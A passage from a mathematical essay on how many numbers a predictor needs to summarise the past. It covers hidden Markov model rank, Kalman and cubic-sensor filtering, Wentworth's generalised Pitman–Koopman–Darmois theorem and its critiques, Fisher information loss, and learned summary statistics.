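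The two-regime model has rank 2, and the probability q that the next symbol is a 1 can serve as the one number. After a 1, q becomes 0.8 − 0.054/q, and after a 0, it becomes 0.2 + 0.054/(1 − q). If q starts at 0.5, it rises to 0.692 after one 1 and to about 0.722 after a second. These formulas give exact forecasts without any reference to the regimes.

*Quantum theory in finite dimension cannot explain every general process* (Fanizza, Lumbreras and Winter, 2022) reviews the theorem that a finite-dimensional linear model exists exactly when the rank is finite. Finite rank does not guarantee a finite hidden Markov model. The paper's counterexample, which dates from work in 1968 and 1970, emits runs of b separated by a's. From a resting state that emits a, a counter jumps to ℓ with probability λ^ℓ sin²(ℓα/2), where λ is at most 1/2, and otherwise stays at rest. It then counts down by one at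 each step, emitting b until it reaches zero.

Since sin²(ℓα/2) = (1 − cos ℓα)/2, the jump probabilities are a sum of three geometric sequences. Each further b shifts these sequences by one place, which multiplies each by a constant, so the distribution of the remaining run is always a combination of the same three sequences. The resting state adds a fourth dimension, and normalisation reduces the four numbers to three.

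In any linear model of this process, the matrix for b must have eigenvalues λe^(iα) and λe^(−iα), and no eigenvalue may be larger in absolute value. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, the eigenvalues largest in absolute value of a finite matrix without negative entries must have angles that are rational fractions of a full turn. If α is not a rational fraction of a full turn, no finite hidden Markov model can generate the process.

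If α is a rational fraction of a full turn, a finite model exists but may be very large. *On the Realization of Hidden Markov Models and Tensor Decomposition* (2020) considers α = 2π/m and gives a hidden Markov model with m + 1 states whose reachable beliefs span only four dimensions. For m = 1,000, three numbers are enough to describe a belief, compared with the 1,000 allowed by the general rule.

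Riechers, Elliott and Shai give an example with two numbers, the Bloch Walk, which a single quantum bit can generate but no finite hidden Markov model can. Its predictive vector is a point (x, z) in a disc of radius 1, starting at the centre. Token 0 has probability (1 + 0.275z)/4 at the setting they use, and moves the point to

x′ = −0.962x/(1 + 0.275z), z′ = (z + 0.275)/(1 + 0.275z).

Token 1 has the same rule with the sign of 0.275 reversed, and tokens 2 and 3 swap the roles of x and z. A classical computer can do this arithmetic. The process requires infinitely many hidden states only if the memory must consist of mutually exclusive states with ordinary probabilities. Fanizza and colleagues also construct processes that no finite quantum system can generate. These also have rank 3, so two numbers are again enough.

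Even the rank can exceed the number of values needed to specify a belief state. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) run three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks side by side and combine their outputs into single tokens. The joint predictive vector varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. But because the five processes are independent, it is always a product of five smaller vectors with two free numbers each. Ten numbers therefore determine it, and the beliefs lie on a curved ten-dimensional surface in the larger space.

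There is no general method for finding out whether a process has a short linear summary. *Implementation and Learning of Quantum Hidden Markov Models* (2022) cites a proof that it is undecidable whether the rank is finite.

### Identifying a belief from forecasts

The numbers in a belief need not be probabilities of hidden states, so one can ask how many forecasts it takes to identify a belief. In *Generative Sequence Modeling for Infinite Memory Processes via Predictive States*, Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi (2026) answer this for a wide class of processes, including ones with real-valued observations. They call a summary of the past a predictive state if it gives the correct distribution of the next observation and can be updated using only its old value and that observation. They prove that such a summary gives the correct distribution of the entire future. The update condition rules out, for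 example, a coin forecaster's summary that contains only the current probability of heads.

Their identification theorem concerns states that lie in a set of dimension p. Each forecast is the expected value, given the past, of the cosine of a randomly weighted sum of future observations plus a random shift. The sum covers a block of observations long enough to tell any two states apart. With probability one, 2p + 1 such forecasts identify the state. This is plausible because pairs of different states form a set of dimension 2p, and requiring two states to agree on one more random forecast typically lowers that dimension by one, so no pairs remain after 2p + 1 forecasts. In practice p is unknown, so the number of forecasts has to be tuned. For recordings of a worm's movement with 41 measurements per time step, three forecasts worked best, which was the smallest number they tried.

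The theorem assumes that the state space is compact and semialgebraic, meaning that it can be described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. It also assumes that different states give different distributions, which vary analytically with the state. The semialgebraic condition excludes fractals. On a line, a semialgebraic set consists of finitely many points and intervals, because a polynomial has finitely many roots. The beliefs of the two-regime model have infinitely many gaps between them, so they don't form a semialgebraic set.

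For a finite hidden Markov model, one can get around this by using a larger state space that includes beliefs no history produces. For the two-regime model, the interval from 0.2 to 0.8 contains all the long-run beliefs and satisfies the assumption with p = 1. For Mess3, the full triangle satisfies it with p = 2. The theorem then requires three forecasts for the two-regime model and five for Mess3, whatever the fractal dimension.

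## Dependent data with unknown parameters or continuous hidden states

An observer who knows a finite hidden Markov model needs only a list of numbers of fixed length, because the only unknown is which of finitely many states the chain is in. If the model's probabilities are also unknown, or if the hidden state is a real number, the list may have to grow, but a fixed length is still enough for some of the most widely used models of dependent data.

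### Counting transitions

Suppose the symbols themselves form a Markov chain, so each depends only on the one before it, and the observer does not know the transition probabilities. Let pᵢⱼ be the probability that j follows i, and Nᵢⱼ the number of times j follows i in the sequence. The likelihood is the probability of the first symbol times the product of pᵢⱼ^Nᵢⱼ over all pairs. The first symbol and the transition counts are therefore sufficient. An alphabet of k symbols gives k² counts, however long the sequence is.

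Symbol counts alone are not enough to forecast the next symbol. The words 00010 and 10000 each contain four 0s and one 1. With a uniform prior on the probability that a 1 follows a 0, the forecast probability of a 1 after a final 0 is (N₀₁ + 1)/(N₀₀ + N₀₁ + 2), which is 2/5 after 00010 and 1/5 after 10000. To update the transition counts, the observer also needs the latest symbol, but the first symbol and the transition counts determine it. For example, a chain of 0s and 1s that started at 0 is now at 1 exactly when N₀₁ exceeds N₁₀.

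Despite the dependence, a fixed number of counts is sufficient here because the log-likelihood is still a sum with one term for each neighbouring pair, and a pair can take only k² values. If each symbol depends on the previous L symbols, the same argument gives k^(L+1) counts. This number is fixed but can be very large. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and L = 1, it is 2.5 billion.

Some real-valued chains also have short summaries. Let each observation be φ times the previous one plus standard normal noise, with φ unknown. The log-likelihood ratio of φ against zero is

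φΣxₜxₜ₊₁ − φ²Σxₜ²/2,

so two running totals are enough.

### Hiding the chain

In the two-regime model, the flip rate r and the probability s that a symbol shows the wrong regime may both be unknown. If s were zero, the symbols would match the regimes exactly, and the number of flips would be sufficient for r.

The words 00010 and 00100 both start with 0, and both contain the pair 00 twice and the pairs 01 and 10 once each. With a = 1 − 2s and c = 1 − 2r, their probabilities differ by

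P(00010) − P(00100) = a²(1 − a²)c²(1 − c)/16.

At r = 1/5 and s = 1/10, the probabilities are about 0.0272 and 0.0251, a ratio of about 1.08. Without noise, a = 1, so the ratio is 1. Since the ratio changes with s, the likelihoods are not proportional, so the first symbol and the transition counts are no longer sufficient.

The noise matters because it allows more explanations of the lone 1. One flip and one misread symbol can produce 00010, if the regimes were 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and the last symbol was misread as 0. No sequence of regimes with a single flip can produce 00100 with at most one misread symbol.

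One pair of words does not show how fast the summary must grow, but the general formula for the likelihood does show something. Write each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1. Let Aₖ be the sum of the products of all pairs of symbols k places apart, which is the number of such pairs that agree minus the number that disagree. A word w of length n then has

2ⁿP(w) = 1 + a²(A₁c + A₂c² + … + Aₙ₋₁cⁿ⁻¹) + terms in a⁴ and higher powers.

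Two symbols k places apart contribute a²cᵏ because each reading multiplies their correlation by a and each chance to flip multiplies it by c. At a = 0 every word has 2ⁿP(w) = 1, so two words with proportional likelihoods must have identical likelihoods and therefore agree on every Aₖ. When the chain is visible, only A₁ matters, and it is the same for 00010 and 00100, but A₂ is 1 for the first word and −1 for the second.

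A lossless summary for unknown r and s must therefore record how often symbols agree at every distance. The 32 words of length five have ten different likelihoods, compared with five when the chain is visible.

A lossless summary of a long word must keep almost all of it. The word's symbols can be read as the +1 and −1 coefficients of a polynomial, and the Aₖ are coefficients of the product of this polynomial and its reverse. Another word can share all the Aₖ only if, up to an overall sign, it comes from reversing some of the polynomial's irreducible factors. A 1971 theorem of Chris Smyth implies that for n = 1,000 at most 12 of these factors differ from their own reverses. So at most 2¹³ words share the same values, and a lossless summary of 1,000 symbols needs at least 987 bits. By comparison, the number of flips in a visible chain of that length takes 10 bits.

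The order also grows with the length n. There are finitely many words of each length, so their distributions form an exponential family, and its order is at least n − 1. For small a, the log-likelihood ratio against a fair coin is close to a² times the sum of the Aₖcᵏ, and varying c involves all n − 1 of the Aₖ. No nontrivial linear combination of them is constant, because each involves different pairs of symbols. If the chain is visible, the order is 1 at every length.

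None of this proves that the number of real values must grow. The Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem does not apply because the symbols are neither independent nor continuous, and a single real number can encode any word in its binary digits. The growing bit count doesn't prove it either, because when r and s are known, the belief also takes a different value after every word but is still one number.

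To forecast, the observer must track the current regime together with r and s. If there are only m candidate pairs (r, s), the joint belief has 2m probabilities, of which 2m − 1 are free, however long the sequence is.

### Hidden states on a continuous scale

When the hidden state is a real number, the belief state is a density over the real line, which could take infinitely many numbers to describe. The Kalman filter, however, needs only a mean and a covariance.

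In the simplest case a hidden position takes a normally distributed step with variance q, and an instrument then reports the position with normal noise of variance R. Suppose the belief is normal with mean m and variance P. The step raises the variance to P + q. After the reading y, the belief is normal again, with

K = (P + q)/(P + q + R), m′ = m + K(y − m), P′ = (1 − K)(P + q).

Let q and R be 1, and let the position start at exactly 0. The readings 1, 2 and 6 move the mean to 0.5, then 1.4, then about 4.23. The variance goes from 0.5 to 0.6 to about 0.615 whatever the readings are, so an observer could compute it in advance, and all the information from the data is in the mean. For a position with d coordinates, the mean has d entries and the covariance matrix has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries.

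The summary stays this short, despite the infinitely many hidden states, because a normal prior combined with normal noise always gives a normal posterior.

This changes if q and R are unknown, and because the readings are continuous, it is possible to prove that the number of real values grows. Suppose nothing is known about the starting position, so that only the differences between successive readings carry information about q and R. If R is zero, the differences are independent and the sum of their squares is sufficient. If R is positive, neighbouring differences are correlated. A fixed sine transform turns N differences into N independent normal variables z₁, …, z_N, and zⱼ has variance q + Rλⱼ, where

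λⱼ = 2 − 2cos(πj/(N + 1)).

The data enter the log-likelihood only through the sum of −zⱼ²/(2(q + Rλⱼ)). Because the λⱼ are all different, the N functions 1/(q + Rλⱼ) are linearly independent, so the likelihood function determines every zⱼ². By the same topological argument as in the theorem's proof, no continuous statistic with fewer than N real values can determine them all for every sample. With a thousand differences, a continuous sufficient statistic therefore needs a thousand real values, even though only two parameters are unknown.

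If there are only m candidate pairs (q, R), the observer can run one Kalman filter for each. The summary then consists of m means and m − 1 log-likelihood ratios.

### The cubic sensor

In these examples the short summary fails because a parameter is unknown. It can also fail when the observer knows the model completely. The standard example is the cubic sensor, in which a hidden position x moves continuously at random and the instrument responds to x³:

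dx = dw, dy = x³dt + dv.

Here w and v are independent Brownian motions, the continuous-time version of a random walk. In a short time dt, the record y changes by x³dt plus noise, and the task is to estimate x from the record so far.

The difficulty comes from combining a moving position with an instrument that responds to x³. If the position never moved, the belief at time t would be the prior times exp(x³y − x⁶t/2), and the current value of y would be sufficient. If the instrument responded to x instead, the Kalman–Bucy filter, the continuous-time form of the Kalman filter, would be exact.

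Together, they rule out any exact filter of the usual kind, as Hazewinkel, Marcus and Sussmann (1983), in *Nonexistence of finite-dimensional filters for conditional statistics of the cubic sensor problem*, showed. They define a filter as a point z in a smooth space of finite dimension, such as ordinary d-dimensional space. The point moves according to

dz = α(z)dt + β(z)dy,

and the filter's estimate is γ(z). The functions α, β and γ must all be smooth. The filter is exact for a function φ if γ(z) equals the expected value of φ(x) given the record, with probability one. It may even break down after some random time, as long as it is exact until then.

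By the theorem, no such filter exists for any φ unless φ is constant apart from a set of length zero. The theorem requires that φ grow no faster than exp(b|x|ʳ) for some b and some r below 4, and that the starting position have a finite fourth moment. The result covers single estimates as well as the whole belief state, so no smooth filter of any finite dimension can compute even the expected position exactly.

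As in the Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem, smoothness stops the filter from packing the record into one number.

### Why no finite filter can keep up

The proof compares the filter with the equation for the belief itself. Let ρ be the belief density before rescaling to a total of one. It satisfies the linear equation

dρ = L₀ρ dt + L₁ρ dy, with L₀ = ½d²/dx² − ½x⁶ and L₁ = x³.

L₀ describes what happens to the density as time passes, and L₁ what happens when y moves. The order in which they act matters, and their commutator measures how much:

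L₀L₁ − L₁L₀ = 3x² d/dx + 3x.

A record that moves up and down in a suitable pattern can also shift the belief in this new direction. Commutators of commutators give further directions. With about 15 more such calculations, Hazewinkel and Marcus showed that the process generates every differential operator with polynomial coefficients. These operators form the Weyl algebra, which has infinitely many dimensions.

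If the instrument responds to x, the same calculation produces only four independent operators. L₀ is then ½d²/dx² − ½x² and L₁ is x. Their commutator is d/dx, and further commutators add only the constant 1. If the position never moves, L₀ and L₁ commute, so the calculation adds no new operators.

A finite filter would have to reproduce these relations, with α in place of L₀ and β in place of L₁. Roger Brockett had proposed this test, called the homomorphism principle. A motion at any given point in the filter's d-dimensional space has only d components, so at most d independent conditions decide whether an operator's counterpart leaves that point where it is. The operators whose counterparts do so form a set closed under commutators. Toby Stafford proved that the only such subset of the Weyl algebra defined by finitely many conditions is the whole algebra. Every counterpart must therefore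 be zero at every point, so the estimate never responds to the data, and φ must be constant.

The argument uses records that rise or fall at a steady rate for a while and then change rate. Such records have probability zero, and the filter only has to be right with probability one, so it could be wrong on all of them. Hazewinkel and colleagues therefore show that the correct estimate and the filter's estimate both vary continuously with the record, so if they agree on almost all records, they agree on all of them. Sussmann (1981), in *Rigorous Results on the Cubic Sensor Problem*, had already sketched analytic results that give the same conclusion when combined with Hazewinkel and Marcus's algebra.

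### How far the result reaches

The theorem applies only to exact filters. In the longer preprint, Hazewinkel and colleagues consider an instrument that responds to x + εx³. For every non-zero ε, the operators again generate the whole Weyl algebra, and the proof carries over almost word for word. Yet when ε is small, the Kalman–Bucy filter for ε = 0 gives a good approximation. So an arbitrarily small change to the model can remove the exact filter while hardly affecting the accuracy of a two-number summary.

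They expected the Weyl algebra to appear for almost all models with polynomial coefficients, but had no general proof. In 1981, Václav Beneš published a class of nonlinear models that have exact finite filters. In one, the position x drifts at rate tanh(x) and the instrument measures x. If the position starts at 0, the belief is the Kalman–Bucy filter's normal density for the model without drift, multiplied by cosh(x) and rescaled, so that normal density's mean and variance determine it.

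The cubic sensor is better evidence for the argument about networks than a fractal set of beliefs, because it is a completely specified process for which no finite list of real values, updated smoothly, gives exact estimates. But that result assumes continuous time and a hidden state that can be any real number, so it does not cover a network that reads one token at a time from a finite hidden Markov model.

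### Sparse causal models

*Generalizing Koopman Pitman Darmois* aims at a theorem for dependent data in general. Wentworth starts with independent continuous variables x₁, …, xₙ that need not have the same distribution, and assumes that a summary G consisting of D real numbers is sufficient for θ.

The first step, as in the proof for independent samples, is to use log odds against a fixed reference value θ₀. Subtracting the prior log odds leaves

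F(G(x)) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where fᵢ(xᵢ) is the list of values log(P(xᵢ|θ)/P(xᵢ|θ₀)), one for every θ. Wentworth calls this an additive summary equation.

*The Additive Summary Equation*, a companion post, turns this into a condition on derivatives. It uses a matrix with one column for each variable, containing the derivative of the right side with respect to that variable. The data affect the right side only through the D numbers in G, so the matrix has rank at most D everywhere.

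Choose a point where the rank is as large as it ever gets, and a set B of at most D variables whose columns span all the others there. Hold the variables in B fixed and vary the rest. Each remaining column must stay in the span of the columns of B, since otherwise the rank would go up. Integrating, each remaining term fᵢ(xᵢ) is a constant plus a combination of at most D fixed functions of θ, with coefficients gᵢ(xᵢ). The likelihood is therefore proportional to

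exp(U(θ)·Σgᵢ(xᵢ)) · ∏P(xᵢ|θ₀) · ∏P(xⱼ|θ),

where the sum and the first product run over the ordinary variables, and the last product runs over the exceptions, the variables in B. At most D variables can be exceptions, and their distributions can have any form.

Suppose 99 instruments measure θ with normal noise of known variance and one measures it with Cauchy noise. The normal readings enter the likelihood through their sum, and the Cauchy reading is an exception. The likelihood has the form above with D = 1, but the sufficient statistic consists of two numbers, the sum and the Cauchy reading. In general, a sufficient statistic with D values implies the form, but the form guarantees only a sufficient statistic with up to 2D values, because the exceptions have to be stored separately. Wentworth confirms in a comment below the post that the sum over the ordinary variables is not sufficient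 by itself.

If the variables all have the same distribution and D is less than n, there are no exceptions. At least one variable has exponential form, and swapping it with a supposed exception leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so that variable must have exponential form too. This recovers the theorem for independent samples, including the fact that one sample size is enough.

For dependent data, Wentworth assumes a causal model in which each variable depends directly on a few others, its parents. The terms are now log(P(xᵢ|parents, θ)/P(xᵢ|parents, θ₀)), so one variable can appear in several of them. Keeping the columns of B fixed also requires fixing the neighbours of the variables in B (their parents, their children and the children's other parents). The exceptions include the variables in B, these neighbours, and the neighbours' children. If no variable has more than k neighbours,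 Wentworth puts the number of exceptions below k²D. In a circuit of simple logic gates, k is 6, so the bound is 36D.

In a Markov chain, each variable in B accounts for at most four consecutive exceptions. If each observation is φ times the previous one plus Cauchy noise, no transition term has the required exponential form, so all of them must be exceptions. With 1,000 observations there are 999 transitions, so a smooth sufficient statistic needs at least 250 values, whereas two are enough when the noise is normal.

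The theorem is much less informative about hidden processes. An observer of a hidden Markov model sees only the symbols, and once the hidden states are averaged out, each symbol generally depends directly on all the earlier ones. Every symbol is then a neighbour of every other, so a single exception can include the whole sequence. The sparse causal graph connects the hidden states, which are not part of the data to be summarised. One example is the noisy random walk with unknown q and R, whose summary grows by one value per reading.

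### The hidden assumptions

The post states the theorem for "continuous random variables" and gives no smoothness condition on G. A reader objected that a measurable map can encode any list of real numbers as a single real number. Wentworth replied that he had assumed differentiability and that the assumption was hidden in the companion post. That post says the definition must exclude space-filling curves because they would make the dimension of a summary meaningless.

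It also suggests that differentiability should be easy to relax by taking limits of differentiable functions. But every continuous function on a bounded region is such a limit, including Denny's function, which is one-to-one almost everywhere. A relaxed theorem would therefore still have to require the factorisation at every sample.

Another reader pointed out that the theorem fails if the support depends on θ, as it does for uniform data on [0, θ], where the maximum is a sufficient statistic. Wentworth accepted the correction.

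### Abstractions and the exponential form

Wentworth's interest in the theorem comes from a theory of abstraction. An abstraction is a small summary of a large system that keeps the information relevant to distant parts of the system. For example, a gear's rotation speed carries information about the motion of every region of the gear, but almost none about the jitter of a single atom. Since causal models in physics are usually sparse, Wentworth concludes that most abstractions should have exponential form. He adds that distributions with approximate summaries should be approximately exponential, because the methods of proof are "smooth".

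The post gives no error bound for the approximate claim. Large Cauchy samples are a difficult case for that claim because, although the Cauchy family is not exponential, their posterior is usually close to normal, so two numbers describe it well.

Soares (2023) raises a more basic objection in *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*. He argues that the theorem is a fairly shallow consequence of a very strong assumption, namely that the short summary G exists. The interesting question is why such summaries are so common, which the theorem doesn't explain because it assumes they exist. In a conversation reproduced in the review, Wentworth suggests that it is enough for θ to be small. Soares disagrees, and Wentworth concedes that he had confused a small θ with the existence of a short G, and that the gap between them is large.

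The examples above support Soares, because they show that a small θ does not guarantee a small G. The location of a Cauchy distribution is a single number, and the noisy random walk has two unknown parameters, yet in both cases the sufficient statistic grows with the amount of data.

The Telephone theorem, another of Wentworth's results, might have supplied the missing summaries. It shows that as information about a starting variable passes along a Markov chain, whatever survives in the long run is carried by quantities that hardly change from one step to the next. In the appendix to *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) note that Wentworth had cited this theorem as a reason to expect low-dimensional summaries, but reply that it places no limit on the dimension. It applies equally to a chain that passes on everything, where the surviving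 summary is as large as the original system.

Chan and colleagues wrote out a formal proof of the generalised theorem, but they doubt its usefulness. The plan had been to use it to show that the low-level details of a system, given its abstractions, follow an exponential family. Wentworth told them that his proof of this had failed and that he thought the statement was probably false. They advise readers interested in abstraction to give the theorem low priority.

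They also object that the definitions of abstraction depend on how one divides a system into variables. For example, if two particles always lie on the same side of a point, their positions share information, but their centre of mass and separation may share none. A similar worry applies to the generalised theorem, because a causal graph that is sparse in one set of variables can be dense in another. Wentworth answered that physical interactions are local, which strongly favours some divisions over others. Jenner was not persuaded, because physicists routinely describe large collections of particles by a centre of mass and distances from it.

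Wentworth largely conceded the point about dimension. He wrote that he had relied on intuitions from physics when he treated stable constraints as low-dimensional, and that they arguably aren't low-dimensional in general. In a comment on Soares's review, he added that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his results to finite approximations.

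## What a fixed-size summary of independent samples loses

The Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem does not distinguish small losses of information from large ones. For Cauchy data, the likelihood determines every observation, so a lossless summary must too, yet one well-chosen number keeps almost all the information about the location. The loss can be measured in units of Fisher information, and for many families it stops growing as the sample gets larger.

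### Fisher information

The score is the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to θ. At the true θ, its average is zero and its variance is the Fisher information, i. For example, a normal observation with mean θ and variance 1 has score x − θ and information 1. The scores of independent observations add, and so do their variances, so n observations carry information ni. By the Cramér–Rao theorem, no unbiased estimator can have a variance below 1/(ni). *Differential Geometry of Curved Exponential Families* (Amari, 1982) states the theorem for several parameters.

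A Cauchy observation has score 2u/(1 + u²), where u = x − θ. We can find the variance of this score using Fisher's picture of lines drawn in random directions through a point. If a line makes an angle φ with the perpendicular, then u = tan φ and the score is sin 2φ. The angle 2φ is uniform over a full circle, and the average of sin² over a circle is 1/2. So the Fisher information i is 1/2, half that of a normal observation with unit variance.

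The score of a statistic T is the average of the full score over all samples with the same T, a result that Efron credits to Fisher in *Exponential Families in Theory and Practice*. The information that T loses is therefore the variance of the full score among samples with the same T, averaged over T. This loss is zero for every θ exactly when T is sufficient, which Vos (2026) derives in *A New Look at the Classical Estimation Problem* as the equality case of a bound on information.

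The mean of n Cauchy observations has the same distribution as one observation, so its Fisher information about the location is 1/2 for every n. In large samples, the median keeps 8/π², or about 81%, of the sample's information. The other 19% is lost however large the sample gets, so with 1,000 observations the median loses as much information as about 190 of them contain.

### Statistical curvature

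The maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂, the value at which the likelihood is highest, loses far less information. How much it loses depends on the family's statistical curvature, which Efron (1975) introduced in *Defining the Curvature of a Statistical Problem*. Efron pictured one-parameter exponential families as straight lines through the space of all distributions and measured how sharply other families bend.

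Take the second derivative of one observation's log-likelihood with respect to θ, and subtract the best linear prediction of it from the score. Call the remainder r. The statistical curvature γ is given by

γ² = Var(r)/i².

In an exponential family of order 1, the log-likelihood is η(θ)T(x) − A(θ) plus a term that doesn't depend on θ. Its first and second derivatives are both linear in T(x), so the second derivative is a linear function of the score and the curvature γ is zero. This can fail for exponential families of higher order, even those with one parameter. The normal family with mean θ and variance kθ² has order 2, and its curvature is positive, with γ² = 2k²/(1 + 2k)³.

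For the Cauchy family, the second derivative of the log-likelihood has variance 5/8 and, by symmetry, no correlation with the score. Dividing 5/8 by the squared Fisher information, i² = 1/4, gives a squared curvature of γ² = 5/2, which matches the γ = √2.5 in Efron's lecture notes. The curvature for a sample of n observations is γ/√n, so for ten Cauchy observations it is 0.5, which Efron considers large. The likelihood of such a small Cauchy sample often has several peaks.

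### The loss from keeping one number

Near its peak the log-likelihood is roughly a parabola, so the score of the whole sample at the true θ is approximately

(θ̂ − θ)J,

where J is minus the second derivative of the log-likelihood at θ̂. Fisher called J the observed information. Among samples with the same θ̂, only J varies, and its variance is about ni²γ². The squared error of θ̂ averages about 1/(ni). Multiplying the two gives the lost information:

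(1/(ni)) · ni²γ² = iγ².

The limiting loss does not depend on the sample size. Kumagai and Inagaki's *尤度関数の因子分解と微分構造* recounts that Efron proved this limit for one-parameter curved exponential families, which are smooth curves within a larger exponential family. Since each observation carries information i, the loss is worth γ² observations.

The Cauchy family is not a curve within any exponential family of finite order, but its likelihood is smooth, so the same calculation applies. As the sample grows, the loss approaches the equivalent of 2.5 observations, which is 2.5% of a sample of 100 and 0.00025% of a sample of a million.

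In other families the loss is smaller still. For the normal family with variance kθ², the theorem requires two continuous values, but in large samples a single value loses at most about a thirteenth of one observation, because γ² is largest at k = 1, where it is 2/27. Efron's notes also include a genetic study of 197 animals of four types, with probabilities that depend on one unknown number. The curvature of the whole sample is 0.0632, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.8 of one observation.

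Other estimators can match the maximum-likelihood estimate to first order and still lose more information. Amari splits the loss of any such estimator into two non-negative terms. The first depends on the curvature of the family, and no such estimator can avoid it. The second depends on the curvature of the sets of samples that share an estimate, and it is zero for maximum likelihood. *Theory of statistical estimation* (Fisher, 1925) was among the early papers on this kind of loss, and Fisher's claim that maximum likelihood loses the least was controversial for decades.

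### Keeping the observed information

The approximation (θ̂ − θ)J also suggests remedying the loss by keeping J as well as θ̂. Consider the Cauchy samples −0.5, 0, 0.5 and −3, 0, 3. Both have median 0 and their highest likelihood at θ = 0, but J is 3.92 for the first and 1.68 for the second. The likelihood at θ = 1 is 0.19 times the likelihood at θ = 0 for the first sample, and 0.59 times for the second. A statistician who kept only θ̂ would have to give both samples the same margin of error.

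Fisher illustrated this with a point in the plane, normally distributed with variance 1 in each coordinate around an unknown position, at angle θ, on a circle of known radius ρ. The best estimate of θ is the direction of the observed point from the centre. If its distance from the centre is r, the observed information is ρr. With ρ = 3, a point at distance 4 gives information 12 and one at distance 2 gives 6. The distance has the same distribution whatever θ is, so alone it gives no information about θ, but it determines how precisely the direction estimates θ.

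Once a summary contains θ̂ and J, the remaining loss comes from the third derivative of the log-likelihood and shrinks as the sample grows. For Cauchy data it is about 7.5/n observations, or 0.075 of an observation when n is 100. Adding each further derivative at θ̂ to the summary lowers the remaining loss by another factor of order n. Higher derivatives matter less because a large sample leaves only a narrow range of plausible θ, over which almost any smooth curve is close to a parabola.

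With several parameters, θ̂ is a list and J is a symmetric matrix. Together they take as many numbers as a Kalman filter's mean and covariance, which is 5,150 for a hundred parameters.

A forecaster also loses little. Suppose a Bayesian with a smooth prior replaces n observations with θ̂ and then forecasts all later observations. The expected extra cross-entropy, summed over all those forecasts, is about γ²/(4n) nats, or 0.009 bits for 100 Cauchy observations. This assumes the forecaster computes θ̂ from the full sample before discarding it. A device that discards each observation as it arrives cannot compute θ̂ exactly, because the next θ̂ depends on more than the previous one and the new observation.

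### Asymptotic sufficiency

The statistician Lucien Le Cam generalized the idea of a nearly lossless summary. Without knowing θ, one can use a sufficient statistic alone to generate an artificial sample with the same distribution as the real one, as with the coin tosses. A statistic is asymptotically sufficient if one can do this approximately, with the artificial sample's distribution approaching the real sample's as n grows. This means that the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event goes to zero.

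Le Cam's theory shows that the maximum-likelihood estimate has this property in ordinary smooth families. The standard conditions are that

- the number of parameters stays fixed;
- the square root of the density changes smoothly with θ, in an average sense that tolerates kinks;
- the Fisher information is finite, positive and continuous in θ;
- the data can locate θ to within a distance of order 1/√n.

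At parameter values θ₀ + h/√n, the log-likelihood ratio against θ₀ is then close to hΔ − ih²/2. The data enter only through Δ, which is approximately normal. So a large sample is almost equivalent to one normal observation with mean θ and variance 1/(ni), even if the original family has infinite order.

These conditions are weaker than the ones behind the constant loss of γ² observations. The Laplace density, ½exp(−|x − θ|), has a kink at θ, so the second derivative that defines J does not exist there. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the median. At the true θ, the score is the number of observations above θ minus the number below, so it depends on how many observations lie between θ and the median. That number varies among samples with the same median, so keeping only the median loses about as much information as discarding 1.6√n observations. This loss grows without limit as n increases,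 but its share of the sample goes to zero; for 10,000 observations, the loss is about 160.

Asymptotic sufficiency can fail if the density has a jump. Let the density be (2/3)exp(x − θ) below θ and (1/3)exp(θ − x) above it. The likelihood doubles each time a candidate θ rises past an observation. Between observations near the true θ, it falls exponentially at a rate of about n/3. Those observations are spaced at distances of order 1/n, so the likelihood is a sawtooth whose peaks get closer together as n grows but don't merge into a smooth curve. The position of the highest peak does not determine the positions of the others, so keeping only that position loses a share of the information that does not shrink to zero as n grows. Keeping a few neighbouring observations as well reduces the loss but does not eliminate it. The position of the highest peak is still a very accurate estimate of θ,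 with an error that shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n.

### Learned summaries

Scientists often have a simulator that produces data for any parameter value but no formula for the likelihood. Approximate Bayesian computation runs the simulator at many parameter values and keeps those whose simulated data resemble the real data. To make the comparison manageable, it replaces each data set with a few summary statistics. *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Prangle, 2015) cites the Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem as a strong reason to expect that no short sufficient summary exists for such models, since exponential families usually have tractable likelihoods and don't need the method.

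A short summary can give a better posterior than a longer one that loses less information, because adding statistics increases the number of simulations needed to reduce the error. According to Prangle, under suitable conditions the mean squared error of a well-tuned version of the method falls like N^(−4/(q+4)), where N is the number of simulations and q the number of statistics. Cutting this error tenfold takes about 32 times as many simulations with two statistics, and about 3,200 times as many with ten.

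A common approach is to train a neural network on simulated data to estimate the parameters with the least squared error. The best possible output is the posterior mean, so the summary has one number per parameter. *Score Matched Neural Exponential Families for Likelihood-Free Inference* (Pacchiardi and Dutta, 2022) describes several such methods. The posterior mean is the right target for point estimates because it gives the smallest expected squared error as the matching tolerance shrinks, but it is generally not sufficient. With a flat prior, the Cauchy samples −0.5, 0, 0.5 and −3, 0, 3 both have posterior mean 0, so a perfectly trained network would give them the same summary.

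In large samples from smooth families this hardly matters, because the posterior mean is very close to θ̂ and also loses about γ² observations' worth of information. A second output trained to predict θ² would supply the posterior variance, which is approximately 1/J, and so recover most of that loss. In other models the posterior mean can be useless at any sample size. For example, it is always zero if the data depend on θ only through θ² and the prior is symmetric around zero.

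Pacchiardi and Dutta instead fit an exponential family to the simulator, using one network to compute the statistics T(x) and another to compute η(θ). Training matches the slope of the log-density in x, which avoids computing the normalising constant A(θ). The learned statistics are sufficient for the fitted family, so any loss comes from the gap between that family and the simulator. More components can narrow the gap but probably make the family harder to fit. In experiments on toy models and a large time-series model, these statistics did at least as well as those from leading alternatives. The theorem only loosely supports choosing an exponential family here, because it concerns independent samples and the network summarises one data set of fixed size.

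## How many bits a near-exact predictor needs

The theorem counts real numbers of unlimited precision, but a computer stores each number in finitely many bits, so a predictor's retained state (everything it carries from one symbol to the next) is finite too. A state of b bits has 2^b possible values, so the predictor can make at most 2^b different forecasts at any given time.

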